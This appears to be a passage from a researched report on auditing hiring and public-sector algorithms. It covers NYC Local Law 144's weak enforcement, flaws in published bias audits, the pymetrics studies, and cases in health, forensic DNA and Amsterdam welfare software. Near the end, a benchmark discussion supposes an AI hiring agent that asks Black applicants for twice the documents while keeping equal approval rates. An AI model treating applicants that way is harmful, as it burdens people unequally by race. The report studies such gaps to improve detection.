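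Employers have a reason to withhold their audit results. Publishing a low impact ratio gives rejected applicants and federal officials evidence to use against them, while publishing nothing risks a city fine. At $1,500 a day, that fine would come to $547,500 a year, more than the $365,000 that a tutoring company called iTutorGroup paid in 2023 to settle the first federal case over discriminatory hiring software. A class action could cost far more than either, but withholding seems low-risk mainly because the city is unlikely to notice.

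### How the definition became so narrow

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked under the law, mostly providers of audits or related services. Those who knew how the city drafted it said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition of a covered tool. The public record fits their account. The department received 46 comments on its last draft. Campaign groups frequently asked it to drop the phrase "substantially assist", warning that employers would use the phrase to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups asked the department to keep the phrase, and it did.

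Some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves, so they were not neutral. Industry also did not get everything it wanted. The department did not adopt a hiring platform's proposal to replace independent auditors with internal teams, and the final rules widened the definition of machine learning. But the rules kept the wording that most affected how broadly the law applied.

Employers that accepted that the law covered them then had trouble getting the audit done. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, partly because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere, but the vendor often holds the data. Some vendors refused to share it, citing trade secrets or the sensitivity of applicants' records. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the vendor was the only adversary in the process, and that the auditing firm had to be "kind of aggressive"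 to get what it needed. Nondisclosure agreements between vendors and employers blocked other requests.

The data that auditors did receive was sometimes unusable. Some employers had not recorded applicants' race or sex, and a few believed that this made bias impossible. The rules forbid auditors to guess these details, but interviewees said that auditors often inferred them from names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because women make up about half the country's population. The rules also give little guidance on which records to include, and the auditor who complained about vendors said a firm could "very easily" pick rows that gave excellent results. The auditor added that their own firm would never do this, but the law includes no check that would detect it.

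Several interviewees said the law helped by giving staff a reason to ask what their company's software was doing, and one said that writing an audit report gave employees outside the technical team a way to join the discussion. These accounts come from people who sell audit services, and none describes a change in who got hired.

### What the Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 helpline and repeated one of the department's reviews. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest summary. Their firm sells bias audits, and DLA Piper, which also described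 the findings, advises employers, so both firms benefit when employers fear enforcement. But their accounts agree with each other and with the Washington Legal Foundation's.

The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

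The choice of companies matters more than either count, because the department's review covered only companies that had made some effort to comply. The department took the 32 from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. It did not check employers that had posted nothing, because they were not on the lists.

For those employers the department relied on complaints, and it received very few. One reason may be that complaints didn't get through. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls never reached the department, and Timko and Schmidt add that a helpline worker told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a working helpline would miss most violations, because the department's guidance asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, and an applicant whose employer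 sent no notice is unlikely to know that a tool was involved.

In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first claim is weak because the department had hardly looked for violations. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, promising clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints and more help from the technology office. But it declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it said it might look at some of them.

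Sources disagree about whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. The Comptroller's reading seems more likely, because the department reviewed those 32 companies without waiting for complaints. Its commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

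No penalty under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by early December 2026, more than three years after enforcement began. The city may have fined employers or settled with them without announcing it. Timko and Schmidt mention rare enforcement actions, but say the department did not follow up to make sure employers had fixed the problems.

This could change under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who took over in early 2026 after running consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale reports that he has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a speech in which he stressed enforcing the city's existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how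 automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

### Governments' own AI

Private employers' reluctance is understandable, because they fear lawsuits and want to keep using their software. Public agencies risk less by listing their tools honestly, but the Comptroller's other audits found similar gaps there.

An April 2025 audit of New York State agencies found that the state's technology office still had no inventory of the AI systems in use more than a year after issuing its AI policy. Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025) quotes the Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, as saying that the policy left agencies "free to determine" what counted as responsible use. According to *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*, a summary by BABL AI, which sells AI audits, none of the agencies he examined regularly audited its AI for accuracy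 or bias. The motor vehicles department had its own oversight policy but exempted its facial recognition system, even though the state's guidelines class such systems as AI.

In New York City, a 2023 audit found no effective framework for governing the AI that city agencies use. By August 2026, the city had carried out only part of what the audit recommended and still relied on agencies to report their own tools (McDonough, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, City & State, 2026). The city replied that its latest annual list documented a record number of tools. But a longer list may reflect better reporting or simply more AI, and nobody outside the agencies can tell which tools are missing.

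### Does a weak first law count against audits?

Supporters of audits can argue that New York tested a badly designed law, not auditing itself. One of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed called it "the first pancake", meaning a failed first attempt that improves later ones. The argument has considerable merit, because most of the problems arose before or after the audit itself, when employers decided whether they were covered and the city failed to check. Company accounts would be unreliable too if each firm could decide whether it needed an auditor and nobody collected the results. New York's experience is therefore weak evidence of what a bias audit achieves when an employer has to give it to a regulator that reads it.

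The reply is less convincing as a forecast, because some of the law's faults did not come from inexperience. Critics warned the city about the definition before it took effect, and industry pressed to keep it. The same companies will lobby other legislatures. Employers will also have a reason to hide bad results wherever publishing them helps someone sue, so a second city could write clearer rules and still see few unfavourable audits.

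Connecticut's new law is based on New York's but is not obviously better, because it leaves out the required audit. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, legislators also removed an earlier draft's requirement that employers explain the main reasons for an adverse decision. Connecticut applicants should at least learn the name of the software that assessed them, which most New Yorkers cannot find out now.

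## Do bias audits detect discrimination?

Bias audits like those New York requires measure differences in selection rates, so they bear mainly on the first stage of a discrimination claim. They can still be useful if their figures show when a tool favours one group over another. The audits that New York employers published give some evidence on whether they do. The history of pymetrics gives more, because outside researchers examined its software twice and reached very different results.

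### What New York's audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits because some covered several tools or positions.

Of these audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the Cornell search described earlier, in which nearly all the ratios were above 0.8, because a single low ratio puts a whole audit among the 53%. A full audit reports up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and fourteen for combinations of the two. When Gerchick and colleagues counted each audit's results for sex, race and combinations separately, 23% of these sets included a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women. In 41%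 of the low results, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's, and the rest followed no clear pattern.

These audits report gaps, but a low ratio is not always a sign of bias, and the law does not require auditors to test whether chance could explain it. Suppose a fair tool passes half of all applicants, and one group has only ten members. There is about a 17% chance that three or fewer of them will pass, which gives a ratio of 0.6 or less if the top group passes at 50%. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some false alarms but also means that many audits give no ratio for Native Hawaiian or American Indian applicants.

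Some auditors also calculated the ratio incorrectly. It should never exceed 1, because the most-selected group is the benchmark, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Most of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes made a lower-scoring group the benchmark. Using the wrong benchmark can hide a disparity. If three groups pass at rates of 60%, 50% and 42%, the third group's ratio should be 0.42/0.60 = 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold commonly used to flag possible discrimination. An auditor who uses the 50% group as the benchmark gets 0.84, which is above it.

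Even a correct ratio can mislead someone who doesn't know what the tool does. Gerchick and colleagues excluded two tools, including a plagiarism detector, from their analysis because being "selected" was bad for the applicant. With such a tool, the group with the highest selection rate fares worst.

### Data that could not have revealed a bias

About three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few such records. Some auditors made up the scores with a random number generator. Random scores treat all groups alike on average, however the hiring tool would have scored the same people, so an audit that uses them doesn't test the tool. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

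When auditors use historical data, they may pool records from many employers that use the same tool, so a bank can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. The results may not apply to the bank, because employers use the same software in different ways. For example, one might interview everyone who scores above 60, and another only those above 90. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. They also found identical results in audits of HireVue's tools posted by different companies, including JetBlue, Pfizer and the retailer Burlington. Pooling could be an innocent explanation, but the audits did not make clear whether it was the reason.

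New York's auditors compare how often each group scores above the median, so their audits can also miss gaps at the higher cut-off an employer may use to choose whom to interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.05/0.15 = 0.33.

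Some organisations made confident claims despite these weaknesses. The dashboard for one audit, which used only test data, showed every result in green. One auditing firm declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed. Applicants can therefore learn very little from a published pass from the firm, though the firm isn't necessarily lenient, because clients can decline to publish bad results.

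### When nobody knows the applicants' race or sex

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. In several audits, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. New York's rules require auditors to report the number of these applicants and exclude them from the calculation.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far the missing applicants could change the results. Suppose that *n* applicants are known to belong to a group, that *s* of them advanced, and that another *x* applicants did not state their group. In the worst case for this group, all *x* belong to it and the tool rejected every one. In the best case, all *x* belong to it and every one advanced. The group's true selection rate must lie between these extremes:

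*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

Dividing the lowest and highest possible selection rates for a group by the top group's rate gives a range for its impact ratio. For example, if 100 of a group's 200 known applicants advanced and the top group's rate is 0.5, the reported ratio is 1.0. If another 100 applicants did not state their group, the true rate could be from 100/300 = 0.33 to 200/300 = 0.67, and the ratio could be from 0.67 to 1.33. The low end breaks the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8. At the high end, this group would have the highest rate, and the other group's ratio would be 0.5/0.67 = 0.75, which also breaks the rule.

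On this assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really be below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, since the people who withhold their details probably don't all belong to one group. A milder assumption is that they are spread across the groups in the same proportions as everyone else. If the group in the example makes up 40% of the known applicants, it gains 40 of the 100 missing applicants, and its ratio is at least (100/240)/0.5 = 0.83. Under this milder assumption, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice either.

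Both percentages measure how often an audit's figures would be compatible with a gap that the audit did not report, not how many tools are biased. Auditors often know whether the applicants of unknown race or sex advanced, and they could use this information to narrow the range. If 50 of the 100 applicants with missing data advanced, then in the worst case the group includes the 50 who were rejected and none who advanced. Its ratio would be (100/250)/0.5 = 0.8 instead of 0.67.

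### How pymetrics tested its own models

Outsiders rarely get the records underlying New York's audits, so the audits cannot show how often a tool that looks fair on paper treats groups unequally in use. One exception is pymetrics, whose software screened applicants using online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each job, at least 50 of the client's current employees played the games. A model learned to distinguish their play from that of other people in pymetrics's database, and recommended applicants who played like the employees.

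The models did not use race or sex, but they can still favour one group over another if the groups play differently. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues found in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that 19 of the 64 measures of play differed significantly between men and women in one client's data.

Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex. The company's data scientists searched for a model that predicted well and satisfied the four-fifths rule in this group. If they found none, they did not release a model. pymetrics (2023) also promised "frequent checks" after release, because applicants may differ from the people in the bias group. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues) quotes an internal company guide that required staff to test for adverse impact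 separately for each combination of position and location.

### What the Northeastern audit covered

Wilson and his team at Northeastern University carried out the 2020 audit mentioned earlier and published the results in 2021. To protect their independence, the auditors did not reveal their test methods in advance, and pymetrics paid the university in full, through a grant, before seeing the findings. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the paper, but the auditors kept the final say over its content.

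The auditors investigated five questions:

- **Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?** It did, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups.
- **Did the models use race or sex as an input?** They did not.
- **Could a client trick the system into releasing a biased model?** The auditors tried by feeding it manipulated employee data. Each time, the software either corrected the bias or failed to produce a model that passed.
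- **Could a careless or dishonest employee release one?** The software would have allowed it, but company procedure required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.
- **Did the way pymetrics filled in missing game data distort the test?** Some groups had more missing data than others, but other ways of filling the gaps barely changed the results.

This audit was more thorough than New York's law requires, but its main gaps were in its scope. The auditors agreed beforehand not to question the company's use of the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. They did not investigate whether the games predict performance at work, which they said was beyond their expertise as computer scientists. They also did not audit the company's yearly checks on models already in use.

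The audit therefore established that pymetrics ran the test it claimed to run, but did not measure what happened to real applicants. Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that if the bias group did not resemble the people applying for a particular job, a model could pass the test and still produce a gap between groups when used. They thought the yearly checks were a reasonable safeguard, but they had not examined those checks.

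The public can easily miss these distinctions. According to Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Frida Polli of pymetrics said the company had hired the Northeastern team to ensure that its tests did not produce a disparate impact by race or gender. A reader could easily take this to mean that the auditors had checked results for actual applicants.

The company's own researchers later published results for actual applicants, covering 60 models that had assessed about 400,000 people for 26 employers. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black applicants and 0.97 for Hispanic applicants, both compared with White applicants, and 0.98 for women compared with men. These averages are well above 0.8, but the Black–White ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10. If those ratios roughly followed a bell curve, about one model in ten had a Black–White ratio below 0.8.

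### What happened job by job

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of pymetrics' records, covering about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research.

The researchers first pooled all the applications, then analysed each position separately, which is how the federal guidelines apply the four-fifths rule. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They excluded positions where too few applicants had stated their race.

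| Group | Share recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

Every group satisfies the four-fifths rule in the pooled figures. When positions are examined separately, 82 showed adverse impact against Black applicants even after correction. That is 10.62% of the 772 positions, out of 1,746 in total, that the researchers could test for this group.

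Anyone who runs hundreds of tests will get some significant results by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sets a stricter threshold so that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged positions, or about four of the 82, are false alarms. Without the correction, 136 positions would be flagged.

Black applicants sent 39,986 applications, 25.87% of their total, to the flagged positions. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most-recommended group for each position, another 11,513 of these applications would have advanced, about 29 in every 100. A smaller share of positions disadvantaged Asian applicants, but more Asian people applied, so their shortfall was larger, at 29,320 applications. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) led with this result.

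Several accounts misreport the 25.87% as a share of applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for the public, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions. The correct figure for applicants is 30.70%, which is higher because some people applied to several positions and count as affected if any one of those positions was. A Taiwanese news report, *史丹佛報告：AI徵才歧視非裔 恐陷「演算法單一文化」* (林, 2026), adds a second error by saying that the tools systematically excluded nearly 26% of Black jobseekers. The tools did recommend some Black applicants for these positions, but at a lower rate than others.

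### How an average can hide a gap

Suppose 100 White and 100 Black applicants apply for each of two jobs, and the same vendor's software screens them all.

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Job B | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job breaks the four-fifths rule, but the total is perfectly equal. Chance is an unlikely explanation for either gap. The test that Bommasani and colleagues used divides the difference between two groups' rates by the amount of variation that luck would normally produce:

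*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. For each job, *z* is 0.2/√(0.6 × 0.4 × 0.02), or about 2.9, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. If Job A is in a warehouse and Job B is at a bank, the software is steering Black applicants away from banking. Recommending other Black applicants for warehouse work does not help someone it wrongly rejects for the bank job.

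Complete reversals like this were probably rare at pymetrics, because only 0.5% of positions showed adverse impact against White applicants after correction. An average can also hide adverse impact in one job by diluting it. Suppose 60% of White applicants pass for every job. Black applicants send a quarter of their applications to a job where only 30% of them pass, and the rest to jobs where 60% pass. Their overall pass rate is 52.5%, which is 0.875 of the White rate. An auditor who calculated only the overall ratio would clear the vendor, although the ratio for one job is 0.5.

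Grouping the positions by occupation still hid adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematics, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although about one position in six showed adverse impact after correction. The combined ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, for both Black and Asian applicants.

New York City's guidance describes a vendor giving an auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge all of it. A vendor with the same record as pymetrics could therefore get a clean audit without breaking any rule. Pymetrics knew that each position should be tested separately, since its own guide called for this. But outsiders do not know whether its staff did so for models in use, or what they did if a model failed.

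On their project's website, Bommasani and colleagues cite the Northeastern audit as an example of earlier research that found little adverse impact because it pooled the vendor's data. That criticism applies better to the company's published averages. The Northeastern auditors mainly examined code and pre-release tests, so analysing their results by position would not have revealed what later happened to applicants. They would have needed records from models in use to find that out.

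### How much weight the evidence can bear

The 2026 study also has a serious missing-data problem, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race. If these applicants could all belong to one group, as in the extreme version of the earlier calculation, the overall pass rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from about 3% to 97%. The milder assumption still gives a range of about 21% to 81%.

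The uncertainty is probably much smaller. Employers decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data at all, so much of the missing data may come from employers that refused, which would not distort the ratios at other employers. pymetrics told the Northeastern auditors that more than 75% of players completed its survey, which fits this explanation. Players also took the survey straight after the games, so they were not responding to a rejection. Still, people who expected prejudice may have been less willing to answer, and nobody knows how their results compared with those of people who did answer.

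Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact, because they could not test positions with too little data or count affected applicants who withheld their race. This is reasonable for the number of people affected, but their estimate of the percentage of positions affected could be too high or too low. The missing data does not make the company's reassuring totals more reliable, because those totals omit the same people.

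The study's records end in 2022, before New York began enforcing Local Law 144. They show what pymetrics's own testing and a voluntary audit failed to prevent, but not whether compulsory audits would have done better. Another company bought pymetrics in August 2022, and the vendor's later models may behave differently, as may tools that read CVs or analyse video interviews.

Some of the applicants were outside the United States. Only 16% gave it as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The researchers applied an American benchmark and racial categories to all the positions, though American law may not cover some of the ones they flagged.

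The researchers also saw only the software's recommendations, not who was hired. They treated "do not recommend" as a rejection, which is plausible because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, far more than most recruiters would read. But some employers may have overruled the software, and interviews could have widened or narrowed the gaps among those who advanced.

Impact ratios don't measure whether the games predict how well someone will do the job, which is perhaps the most important unknown. The Northeastern auditors did not test this, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of it. An employer might be able to justify some of the gaps in court if the games predict performance well. If they predict it badly, the software was turning away applicants of every race for no good reason.

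It is also unclear whether the software was more or less biased than the recruiters it partly replaced. Bommasani and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. This figure can't be compared directly with the 10.62% for pymetrics. The experiment measured how employers responded to names on otherwise similar applications, while the pymetrics figure measures differences between real groups of applicants, who may have differed in other ways.

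### Unfairness that impact ratios miss

Impact ratios compare groups within one process, so they cannot show whether the same people are being rejected by every employer they apply to. This can happen when many employers use one vendor. Among people who applied for four positions through pymetrics, 10% received no recommendation. If four employers each rejected 42% of applicants independently, about 3% of applicants would be rejected by all four. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, compared with almost nobody if the decisions had been independent. In the experiment with fictitious applications, where employers did not share one screening system, the number of applicants rejected by every employer was close to what independent decisions would produce.

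This is partly because different companies sometimes shared a model. The researchers found 42 shared models, and an applicant rejected by one of them at one company would also be rejected at the other. pymetrics also reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them in many applications.

The researchers then asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through its other models, and got usable results for 939 people and 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each person. But in a more realistic simulation, where people applied only for jobs connected to those they had already sought, an applicant needed about 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions were independent. If the people rejected every time came equally from every race and sex, every impact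 ratio would be 1, and a bias audit would find nothing wrong.

An impact ratio also can't show whether race itself influenced a decision, because it compares groups of different people. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of pre-deployment tests for AI agents, changes only the applicant's name and checks whether the decision changes. The two methods can give different results. A tool might reverse some decisions in favour of Black applicants and an equal number against them because of their names, and still have an impact ratio of 1. Another might ignore names but have a low ratio because it relies on something correlated with race. The pymetrics games gave the software no names, so swapping names would not have revealed the gaps that Bommasani and colleagues found.

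The same tests check for unequal treatment that leaves the final decision unchanged. An agent may approve two candidates but give one a lower score, which could matter if the employer ranks them. It may also ask for more evidence about candidates from some groups. *AgentFairBench* notes that current audits of hiring tools do not examine such differences. An agent could ask Black applicants for twice as many documents, approve them at the same rate as other applicants, and receive a perfect impact ratio.

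## Why systems that pass their checks still cause harm

The pymetrics models passed the company's own tests and an outside audit, yet dozens of them recommended Black applicants at much lower rates than other applicants. Systems used in medicine, criminal justice, welfare and everyday chat have also passed their checks and then done damage or put people at risk. Sometimes the auditors did poor work, for example by testing only easy cases. In other cases they measured accurately, but what they measured had little to do with the harm. Stricter auditing corrects poor work, but it doesn't help when auditors measure the wrong thing.

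### The system does the wrong task well

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

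The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs would cost the most. The software predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes, so an auditor who compared its accuracy by race would have found nothing wrong. But Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score.

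This happened because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. In the hospital's records, White patients averaged 1.2 active chronic illnesses and $7,540 in yearly costs, or about $6,300 per illness. Black patients averaged 1.9 illnesses and $8,442, or about $4,400 per illness. They also had fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. One explanation the researchers suggested, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, is that poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor even when insured. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of patients automatically identified for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

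A bias audit like New York's would have identified the wrong group as disadvantaged. Black patients made up about 12% of the records but 17.7% of those automatically selected, so the software selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients. The impact ratio for White patients is 2.8/4.5, or about 0.63, which is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. An auditor would have reported possible bias against White patients, because the rule compares selection rates without adjusting for how sick each group is.

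Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the software as "competently predicting the wrong thing". *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that a conventional validity test would have approved cost as a reliable measure. Both are judgments about a hypothetical ordinary audit, but the figures support them. Better statistics would not have helped an auditor who accepted cost as the target.

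The developer confirmed the problem in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a new score that combined predicted costs with predicted health. Under the original score, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The new score reduced that gap by 84% in the developer's data. The researchers could trace the cause because they had the software's inputs and outputs and the patients' later health records. Outside auditors rarely get such data.

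### The standard sets too low a bar

The DNA software described earlier is closer to a case of poor auditing. All five test reports that Jin and colleagues read were about STRmix, which its developers say 91 American laboratories use. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA results would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if an unknown person had. A ratio of 1,000 is evidence against the suspect, so the worst error is a high ratio for someone whose DNA is not in the sample.

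Jin and colleagues listed everything the standard says laboratories "shall" do, gave unclear requirements their most lenient reading, and looked for any passage in the reports that could satisfy each requirement. This method shows how little a laboratory can do and still claim to comply, though a strict inspector might reject some of the same reports. They then compared the reports with the standard's own aims, from choosing what to test to publishing the results.

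The main gap was in testing the analysts who estimate how many people contributed to a sample. The laboratories in Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number when they tested how well it distinguished contributors from non-contributors. New York's 2021 tests used analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software then excluded some real contributors. In its report, the New York laboratory said a trained analyst would notice and correct some errors, but it had not tested whether analysts do.

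The laboratories also left out difficult samples. Relatives share more DNA than strangers, so mixtures that include them are more likely to implicate an innocent person. Only Colorado and Maryland made mixtures specifically to test this risk. All five reports measured accuracy on samples from one person, the easiest kind, although the standard also allows accuracy tests on simple two-person mixtures. A memo from the Colorado laboratory's quality director indicates that the developer supplied the audit's summary and data, so the company may have done much of the testing of its own product.

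None of the laboratories clearly said in advance what result would count as a failure. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly linked up to 1.3% of non-contributors to a sample and missed up to 16% of real contributors. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". That rate of false links might be acceptable for a lead in an investigation but not for evidence at a trial. The report did not discuss which error rates prosecutors or defence lawyers would accept.

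Limits on use can protect defendants. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded the results of such software because the samples fell outside the range the laboratories had established in their own tests. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the evidence. If a laboratory sets no range, the defence cannot argue that a sample fell outside it, so a laboratory that tests less thoroughly may find it easier to get its results into court.

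The study does not show that the standard made testing worse. Three of the five reports were older than the standard and a fourth did not mention it, which suggests that laboratories could comply without changing much. There are probably about 100 such reports in the United States, so these five may not be typical. Two of its authors often testify as experts in cases involving this software, which gives them knowledge of the subject and a professional stake in it.

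### Test conditions differ from real use

Amsterdam had strong reasons to be careful with welfare software. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. In 2019, the city had begun designing Smart Check, a system to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped the software would let it investigate fewer people and find more errors.

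Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. A council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some of the variables but still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

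The city also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four definitions, using results that journalists obtained for the first version of the model. In the table, R is the number of applicants the model correctly flagged, W the number it wrongly flagged, and C the number it correctly left alone.

| Question | Calculation | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
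|---|---|---|---|
| What share of all applicants does the model flag? | (R + W)/all | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of all applicants does it wrongly flag? | W/all | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| What share of those who need no investigation does it flag? | W/(W + C) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| What share of those it flags does it flag wrongly? | W/(R + W) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests bias against Dutch ones. A model generally can't equalise all four if the groups really differ in how often their applications need investigation. Amsterdam chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was a reasonable choice, but a different one could have led to the opposite conclusion about the same software.

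By the city's measure, the first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team reweighted the training data so that, among past applications that had deserved investigation, those from people with Western nationalities counted for more and the rest for less. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. In tests on earlier applications, most of the gap disappeared. The city announced in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's online Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

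In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had but was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Part of the explanation is that the training data differed from the real applicants. More than half of the past cases in it were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off score was therefore too low, which would explain why the model flagged so many people but not why the bias changed direction. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose, for illustration, that half the applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged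 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. A gap that wide would occur about 16% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike.

Most of the auditing was competent. The city chose a measure, looked for bias, found it and tried to correct it. But it tested the correction on old applications, which could not show how the model would treat new applicants. Its tests also left out some groups, including parents. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants, and that the correction had widened this gap.

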